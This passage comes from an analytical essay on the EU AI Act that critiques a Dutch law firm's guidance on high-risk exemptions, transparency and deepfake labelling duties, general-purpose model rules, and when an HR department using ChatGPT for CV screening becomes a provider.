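ICTRecht gives a similar warning about the GDPR, which generally forbids letting AI take decisions about people without explicit consent or a specific legal basis. Organisations often add a human reviewer to avoid this ban. The firm says this works in theory but carries a very large risk that the review becomes a formality. Reviewers need the means to carry out a real check and the authority to overrule the system, even if they do so regularly. The firm also warns that people overseeing systems under the AI Act soon lose concentration and start routinely following the system, a tendency known as automation bias.

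As a remedy, the firm prefers to involve a person only when the system exceeds a set limit or encounters an unusual case. That may be sensible oversight for a system already classified as high-risk, but it would be a poor choice for a provider that wants an exemption. The system would handle all the ordinary cases by itself, making it harder to argue that it does not materially influence decisions.

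### Who decides, and who checks

The provider decides whether its system qualifies. It must document its reasons before it sells the system or puts it into service, and ICTRecht also tells providers to write a clear justification in advance. The European Commission expects the documentation to describe the system's intended purpose, why it falls under Annex III, which condition applies and why, and why the system does not profile anyone. For a CV extractor, the last point would probably need the most care, because the provider would have to explain that the software handles a great deal of personal data but does not use any of it to assess applicants.

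If the exemption is valid, the high-risk requirements do not apply to the provider or the deployer. Under the original Article 6(4), the provider must still register the system in an EU database. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would have abolished this duty and kept only the documentation requirement. However, the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 list registration as a duty and encourage deployers to check the database before buying a system. This suggests that registration survived the negotiations, but the draft predates the final regulation, so providers need to check the amended wording of Articles 6(4) and 49(2).

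One objection to self-assessment is that it invites under-classification. A provider that finds its own system exempt saves the cost of a conformity assessment, and no outside body has to agree before the system goes on sale. However, authorities can demand the file at any time, evaluate the system themselves, and order the provider to bring it into line with the high-risk requirements. They can also fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid those requirements. According to ICTRecht, the maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

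These powers make a dishonest file risky, because an authority can compare the provider's written reasons with the product. They are less effective against a provider that never writes a file because, like the Dutch probation service with OxRec, it does not think it has an AI system. Registration matters because an authority can only request a file if it knows that the system exists. Without the database, it would depend on complaints, incidents and its own investigations to find exempted systems. How well the checks work is still unknown, because the rules for Annex III systems do not apply until December 2027.

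Under the original Article 6, the European Commission can add to or modify these conditions if there is concrete and reliable evidence that some listed systems pose no significant risk. It must delete a condition if similar evidence shows that this is necessary to maintain the level of protection. No change may lower the overall level of protection.

### Status of the guidelines

The Commission was supposed to publish its guidelines on Article 6 by 2 February 2026, but the draft did not appear until 19 May. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026), a software vendor's guide, reports that the Commission extended the consultation from 23 June to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. No final version had appeared by early December.

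Even the final version will not be binding, but Secure Privacy expects supervisors to start from it, so a provider that departs from it will need well-reasoned documentation. A provider that relies on one of the draft's examples, such as the searchable CV database, should record which version it used and recheck the example when the final version is published.

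## Transparency duties and general-purpose models

Article 50 may require disclosure that AI is involved, whether or not a system is high-risk. In the TechTarget interview, Engelfriet named technical robustness as one of three marks of trustworthy AI. The TechTarget article explains that the Act supports robustness by requiring transparency about what a system is designed to do, such as act as a chatbot. The interview does not go through Article 50 or the rules for general-purpose models, so the worked examples again come from ICTRecht.

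### Who has to disclose what

Article 50 divides four duties between providers and deployers. Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that people know they are dealing with AI. They must also mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a form that software can read and detect. Deployers who use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on people must tell them. Deployers must also disclose deepfakes and any AI-generated text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. All four duties have exceptions for law enforcement.

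The company behind an image generator adds the hidden marking to a deepfake, and the advertiser or publisher that uses the image adds the visible label. ICTRecht describes the label as the hidden marking made visible, which makes the two steps look like one task for one party.

### Four examples

A customer-service bot has to make clear that it is AI. The provider can leave out the notice if this is obvious, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) limit the exception to cases with almost no doubt. An internal assistant for properly trained staff can qualify, but helpdesk chatbots do not. A sentence such as "You are interacting with an AI system" at the start of the chat is usually enough, though complaints handling and financial advice are likely to need reminders during the conversation. A line in the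 terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is calling the bot an "assistant". If a shop buys a ready-made bot, the software company is responsible for the notice. If the shop builds its own bot and runs it under its own name, the shop is the provider and has that responsibility.

ICTRecht adds that a bot that may take decisions must disclose this separately. That duty comes from Article 26(11) and is narrower than the firm suggests, because it applies only to deployers of high-risk systems that make or help make decisions about people. A bot that decides on refunds for late parcels is not on the Annex III list, so the AI Act requires only the ordinary notice.

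According to the firm, an AI-written email needs no label because it is not meant to inform the public. That is correct for the deployer's duty to label text, but the provider's duty for interactive systems can still apply. If an AI agent writes and sends the email on its own, the recipient is dealing with AI. The European Commission suggests a label at the top of such a message and expects the agent to disclose whom it is acting for. If an employee properly reviews an AI draft before sending it, the recipient is dealing with the employee and no notice is necessary. The duty probably still applies if an employee approves hundreds of drafts unread, since the mere possibility of human review does not remove it.

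An AI-written news report on a matter of public interest needs a label unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper that publishes automated election reports unread, for example, must label them. ICTRecht leaves out the condition of editorial responsibility and wrongly says that the requirement of "marking" lapses after human review. The exception removes only the newspaper's duty to add a visible label. The provider of the writing tool must still mark the text in machine-readable form, unless the tool only did standard editing or did not substantially alter what the journalist wrote.

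A realistic fake photograph, say of a minister accepting an envelope of cash, needs both the hidden marking and a visible label. Article 3(60) defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. The test in the firm's factsheet is whether the image is meant to imitate reality, while the Act's test is how it would appear. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, writing about the May draft of the guidelines, notes that the label is required even if nobody intended to deceive. Evidently satirical or artistic work needs only a lighter form of disclosure.

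The duty to label a deepfake image depends on who made it as well as what it shows. A foreign company that uses a celebrity deepfake in an advertisement shown in the EU has to label it. A private person who makes a deepfake for purely personal reasons and posts it on social media does not have to, according to the European Commission, and the platform that spreads it is not a deployer either. Viewers of such images depend on the hidden marking and on the platform's willingness to read it.

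### Hidden marking and the December deadline

ICTRecht says that the well-known generators use Content Credentials, invisible codes that let sites such as LinkedIn and Instagram show a logo. These may not be enough, because the guidelines also require providers to make a means of detection available and to use marking that survives common alterations and deliberate attacks as far as is technically feasible. Content Credentials are metadata attached to a file, and a screenshot does not preserve them. The European Commission accepts less robust metadata alone only in narrow cases, such as a car navigation system whose output cannot leave the car. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the code of practice on AI-generated content generally calls for providers to use several layers of marking.

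Text is harder to mark than images. A member of the AI Act Advisory Forum, which gives the Commission independent expertise, also raises a privacy problem. In *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, abeldantas compares a hidden marker that travels with text to a tracking cookie. The guidelines exclude some material that is pointless or awkward to mark, including source code, single words and messages that only machines read.

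The transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026. For systems already on the market before that date, the Digital Omnibus gave providers until 2 December 2026 to comply with the machine-readable marking duty. Chatbot notices and deepfake labels had no grace period. Faegre Drinker puts the maximum fine for breaching the marking duty at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

The guidelines are not binding. The Commission approved their content on 20 July 2026, but they would apply only after formal adoption in all languages, according to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). By November, the Commission's website offered the guidelines in 23 languages and described them as adopted.

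### Rules for general-purpose models

ICTRecht's factsheet calls generative AI such as ChatGPT "general-purpose AI" and treats it as one category, but the Act separates the model from the system built on it. The Amsterdam lawyer de Weerd (2025) borrows a comparison in which the model is the engine and the system is the car. ChatGPT is a system. The Dutch government guide *Veelgestelde vragen Generatieve AI compliance*, by van Ham, van Deijck and colleagues, notes that ChatGPT can run on several different models.

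A model is general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and other companies can build it into their own products. Being widely used is not enough. De Weerd gives the example of a model that only transcribes speech, which would not qualify even if hundreds of products used it.

Article 53 gives the provider of a general-purpose model four main tasks:

- keep technical documentation that the authorities can request
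- give companies that build on the model the information they need to understand its abilities and limits
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training

The firm explains the documentation well. A company that builds a product on someone else's model cannot see how the model was trained, and could hardly meet its own duties without information from the provider. But when asked about collecting training data from the internet, ICTRecht says that the Act adds nothing beyond transparency. This overlooks the copyright policy, under which a developer must, among other things, identify and respect cases where rights holders have reserved their works from text and data mining. A developer that collects web pages therefore needs a way to recognise such reservations, even though the Act does not settle whether the collecting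 was lawful.

These rules have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission itself supervises compliance through its AI Office. They became enforceable a year later, according to the headline of Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

### Systemic risk and the 10^25 threshold

Providers of the most capable models have extra duties because these models can pose a systemic risk, meaning harm on the scale of society. ICTRecht's examples are a model that readily helps people develop chemical weapons and one that promotes discrimination on a large scale. Under Article 55, providers must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its infrastructure against cyberattacks.

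According to the firm, lawmakers could not work out how to measure whether a model has such risks, so they chose a numerical limit of 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is a single calculation with decimal numbers, such as an addition or multiplication. A chip performing 10^15 of them per second would take about 317 years to reach the limit, and 10,000 such chips would take about twelve days.

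The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but the Commission may reject the argument.

A model trained with less compute than the threshold, such as 9 × 10^24 operations, avoids the presumption but can still fall under Article 55. The Commission can designate it, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. De Weerd groups the designation criteria into scale, capabilities and number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold. This flexibility matters because training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. As de Weerd notes,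 language models have become better at reasoning partly by using more computing power when they generate an answer, which a count of training operations does not include.

De Weerd argues that hallucination, in which a model makes up facts, is probably not a systemic risk. The Act's definition covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and a more capable model should hallucinate less. This is a persuasive reading of the definition. He also argues that the effects on society will be limited, but that is a prediction and may prove wrong.

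A voluntary code of practice fills in the details, and one of its commitments covers who inside the company is responsible. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles the company has to assign: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The company must also give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power.

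### Limits of the open-source exemption

The European Commission confirms that providers and deployers of open-source AI systems must comply with the transparency duties in Article 50. Anyone who releases a free image generator as a working application must therefore mark its output. This duty does not cover the release of only a model or a software component, which is not yet an AI system, although the Commission encourages marking there too. ICTRecht omits the transparency duties when it says that open-source systems and models are in principle exempt from the Act unless they carry out a banned practice or someone uses them for a high-risk purpose.

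The open-source exemption is smaller still for general-purpose models. Article 53 exempts open-source providers from the two documentation duties if they publish the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and information on its architecture and use. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose a systemic risk, so a company that publishes the weights of a very large model has the same duties as a company with a closed model of that size.

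### Is ChatGPT a recruitment system?

ICTRecht argues that it makes no sense to check general-purpose AI for high-risk uses or banned practices, because it has no specific intended use to test. It raises the point in asking whether ChatGPT is a recruitment system because it can assess a CV. De Weerd agrees as far as Annex III is concerned, since the list refers to systems "intended" for certain uses and a general-purpose system has no specific intended use.

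This argument works for the model underneath ChatGPT, which Article 6 does not classify. It is less convincing for ChatGPT itself, because the provider's instructions and advertising show what it is intended for. Having many purposes also does not mean that a system has no intended purpose. In its draft high-risk guidelines, the European Commission says that a system meant to evaluate people can be covered even if this is only one of its purposes.

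Paragraph 12 of the same draft covers general-purpose systems. If the provider presents its system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, and the system will be high-risk. Banning a use in the terms of service does not help if the provider's examples or marketing promote it, for instance in an advertisement that shows recruiters how to compare candidates.

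The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as effectively a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes. It notes that many providers expressly mention human resources and recruitment in their marketing. On this reading, a system can be high-risk because its provider has not given it a specific purpose, which reverses the firm's answer.

Large model providers object that paragraph 12 would make almost every general-purpose model high-risk, since such a model can be used for anything. abeldantas, who attended the Advisory Forum's first meeting, where the draft was discussed, calls this a straw man. For paragraph 12 to make a system high-risk, the provider must have presented it as suitable for everything and failed to limit the high-risk uses; capability alone is not enough. abeldantas adds that providers can block particular uses, since they already train their models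 to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions.

The reply is right about the wording, but the comparison with bombs is only partly apt, because almost nobody has a good reason to ask for a bomb recipe, while a job seeker may well want comments on their own CV. A filter that blocked every CV would stop harmless uses, and one that tried to recognise recruiters would be easy to fool. However, paragraph 12 calls for limits that are clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials, and does not clearly require either kind of filter.

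The draft's definitions give the providers a better argument. Paragraph 10 treats "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as outside the intended purpose. Under paragraph 12, however, high-risk uses will fall within that purpose in particular where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. If a provider says nothing about recruitment, it is hard to tell which paragraph covers a recruiter's use of its chatbot. The final guidelines may settle this. For now, the firm's answer is too categorical, and a provider that wants to stay out of the high-risk class should clearly exclude recruitment and stop advertising its chatbot for that use.

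### Whether the bans reach general-purpose systems

The firm also says that checking general-purpose AI for banned practices makes no sense. That is harder to defend, because Article 5 depends less on intention. De Weerd notes that it applies to what a system actually does, so a general system arguably falls under it if people can use it for a banned practice. The Commission took roughly this position in its 2025 guidelines on the bans. It expects providers to build in feasible and proportionate safeguards, and not to release systems that are reasonably likely to engage in a banned practice or be used for one.

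De Weerd rejects this view for three reasons. The safeguards have to go into the model, while the Commission places the duty on the provider of the system. The maximum fine of 7% of turnover is meant for companies that deliberately build banned applications, not for careless ones. Providers also cannot know in advance which safeguards will be enough.

His objection about safeguards is strong for a small company that builds a chatbot on somebody else's model, but weak for a company like OpenAI that provides both the model and the chatbot. The point about uncertainty is fair. Since he wrote, lawmakers have added the bans on sexual imagery, which also cover poorly protected general image generators, so testing a general-purpose system makes sense for those bans at least. The new bans could still support de Weerd's view of the older ones, since lawmakers would hardly have needed to mention such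 generators if Article 5 already covered any system that people could misuse.

### How an HR department becomes a provider

The second part of ICTRecht's answer is that an HR department may become a provider if it sets up ChatGPT to screen CVs. The legal basis is Article 25(1), which turns a deployer or another party into a provider in three situations:

- (a) it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market
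- (b) it substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk
- (c) it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk

The HR department falls under (c) because it gives a general-purpose system the purpose of selecting applicants, which is on the Annex III list. The Article 6(3) exception does not apply, because ranking CVs involves profiling. Once the rules for Annex III systems apply in December 2027, the employer, as the legal entity, has to carry out the conformity assessment, write the technical documentation and register the system.

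The firm's conclusion about the HR department assumes that ChatGPT was not already high-risk. If paragraph 12 of the draft made it high-risk from the start, (c) would not apply, because it covers only systems not classified as high-risk. The employer would remain a deployer unless it put its own name on the system or modified it substantially, and OpenAI would have the provider's duties. A provider that excludes recruitment as a use therefore moves much of the burden to its customers.

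It is also unclear how much a department has to do before it changes the purpose. The firm's example involves extensive configuration, but Van Ham and colleagues suggest that less can be enough. In their example, an employee asks a system meant for drafting replies to applicants for an opinion on a candidate. They say that such unintended use can make the organisation a provider. They apply the same reasoning to VLAM-chat, a chatbot for Dutch ministries that is not designed for high-risk uses, and recommend clear instructions and staff training to prevent such use.

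The lower bar protects applicants better, since a rejection hurts just as much whether the prompt was short or long. But "modify the intended purpose" suggests something more lasting than a single question, and requiring a conformity assessment for one pasted CV would be absurd. A standing instruction that every recruiter uses is a much clearer case of modification. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may clarify what counts. Until then, an employer that does not want to become a provider should forbid occasional questions about applicants as well as purpose-built tools.

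An employer that does want to build the tool may find it difficult to comply. Under Article 25(2), the original provider must cooperate with the new one and supply the necessary information and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The exclusion that keeps a chatbot out of the high-risk class can thus also leave the HR department without the documents it needs. If the department builds directly on the model instead of the chatbot, Article 53 still entitles it to information about the model's abilities and limits, but that may be much less than a conformity assessment requires.
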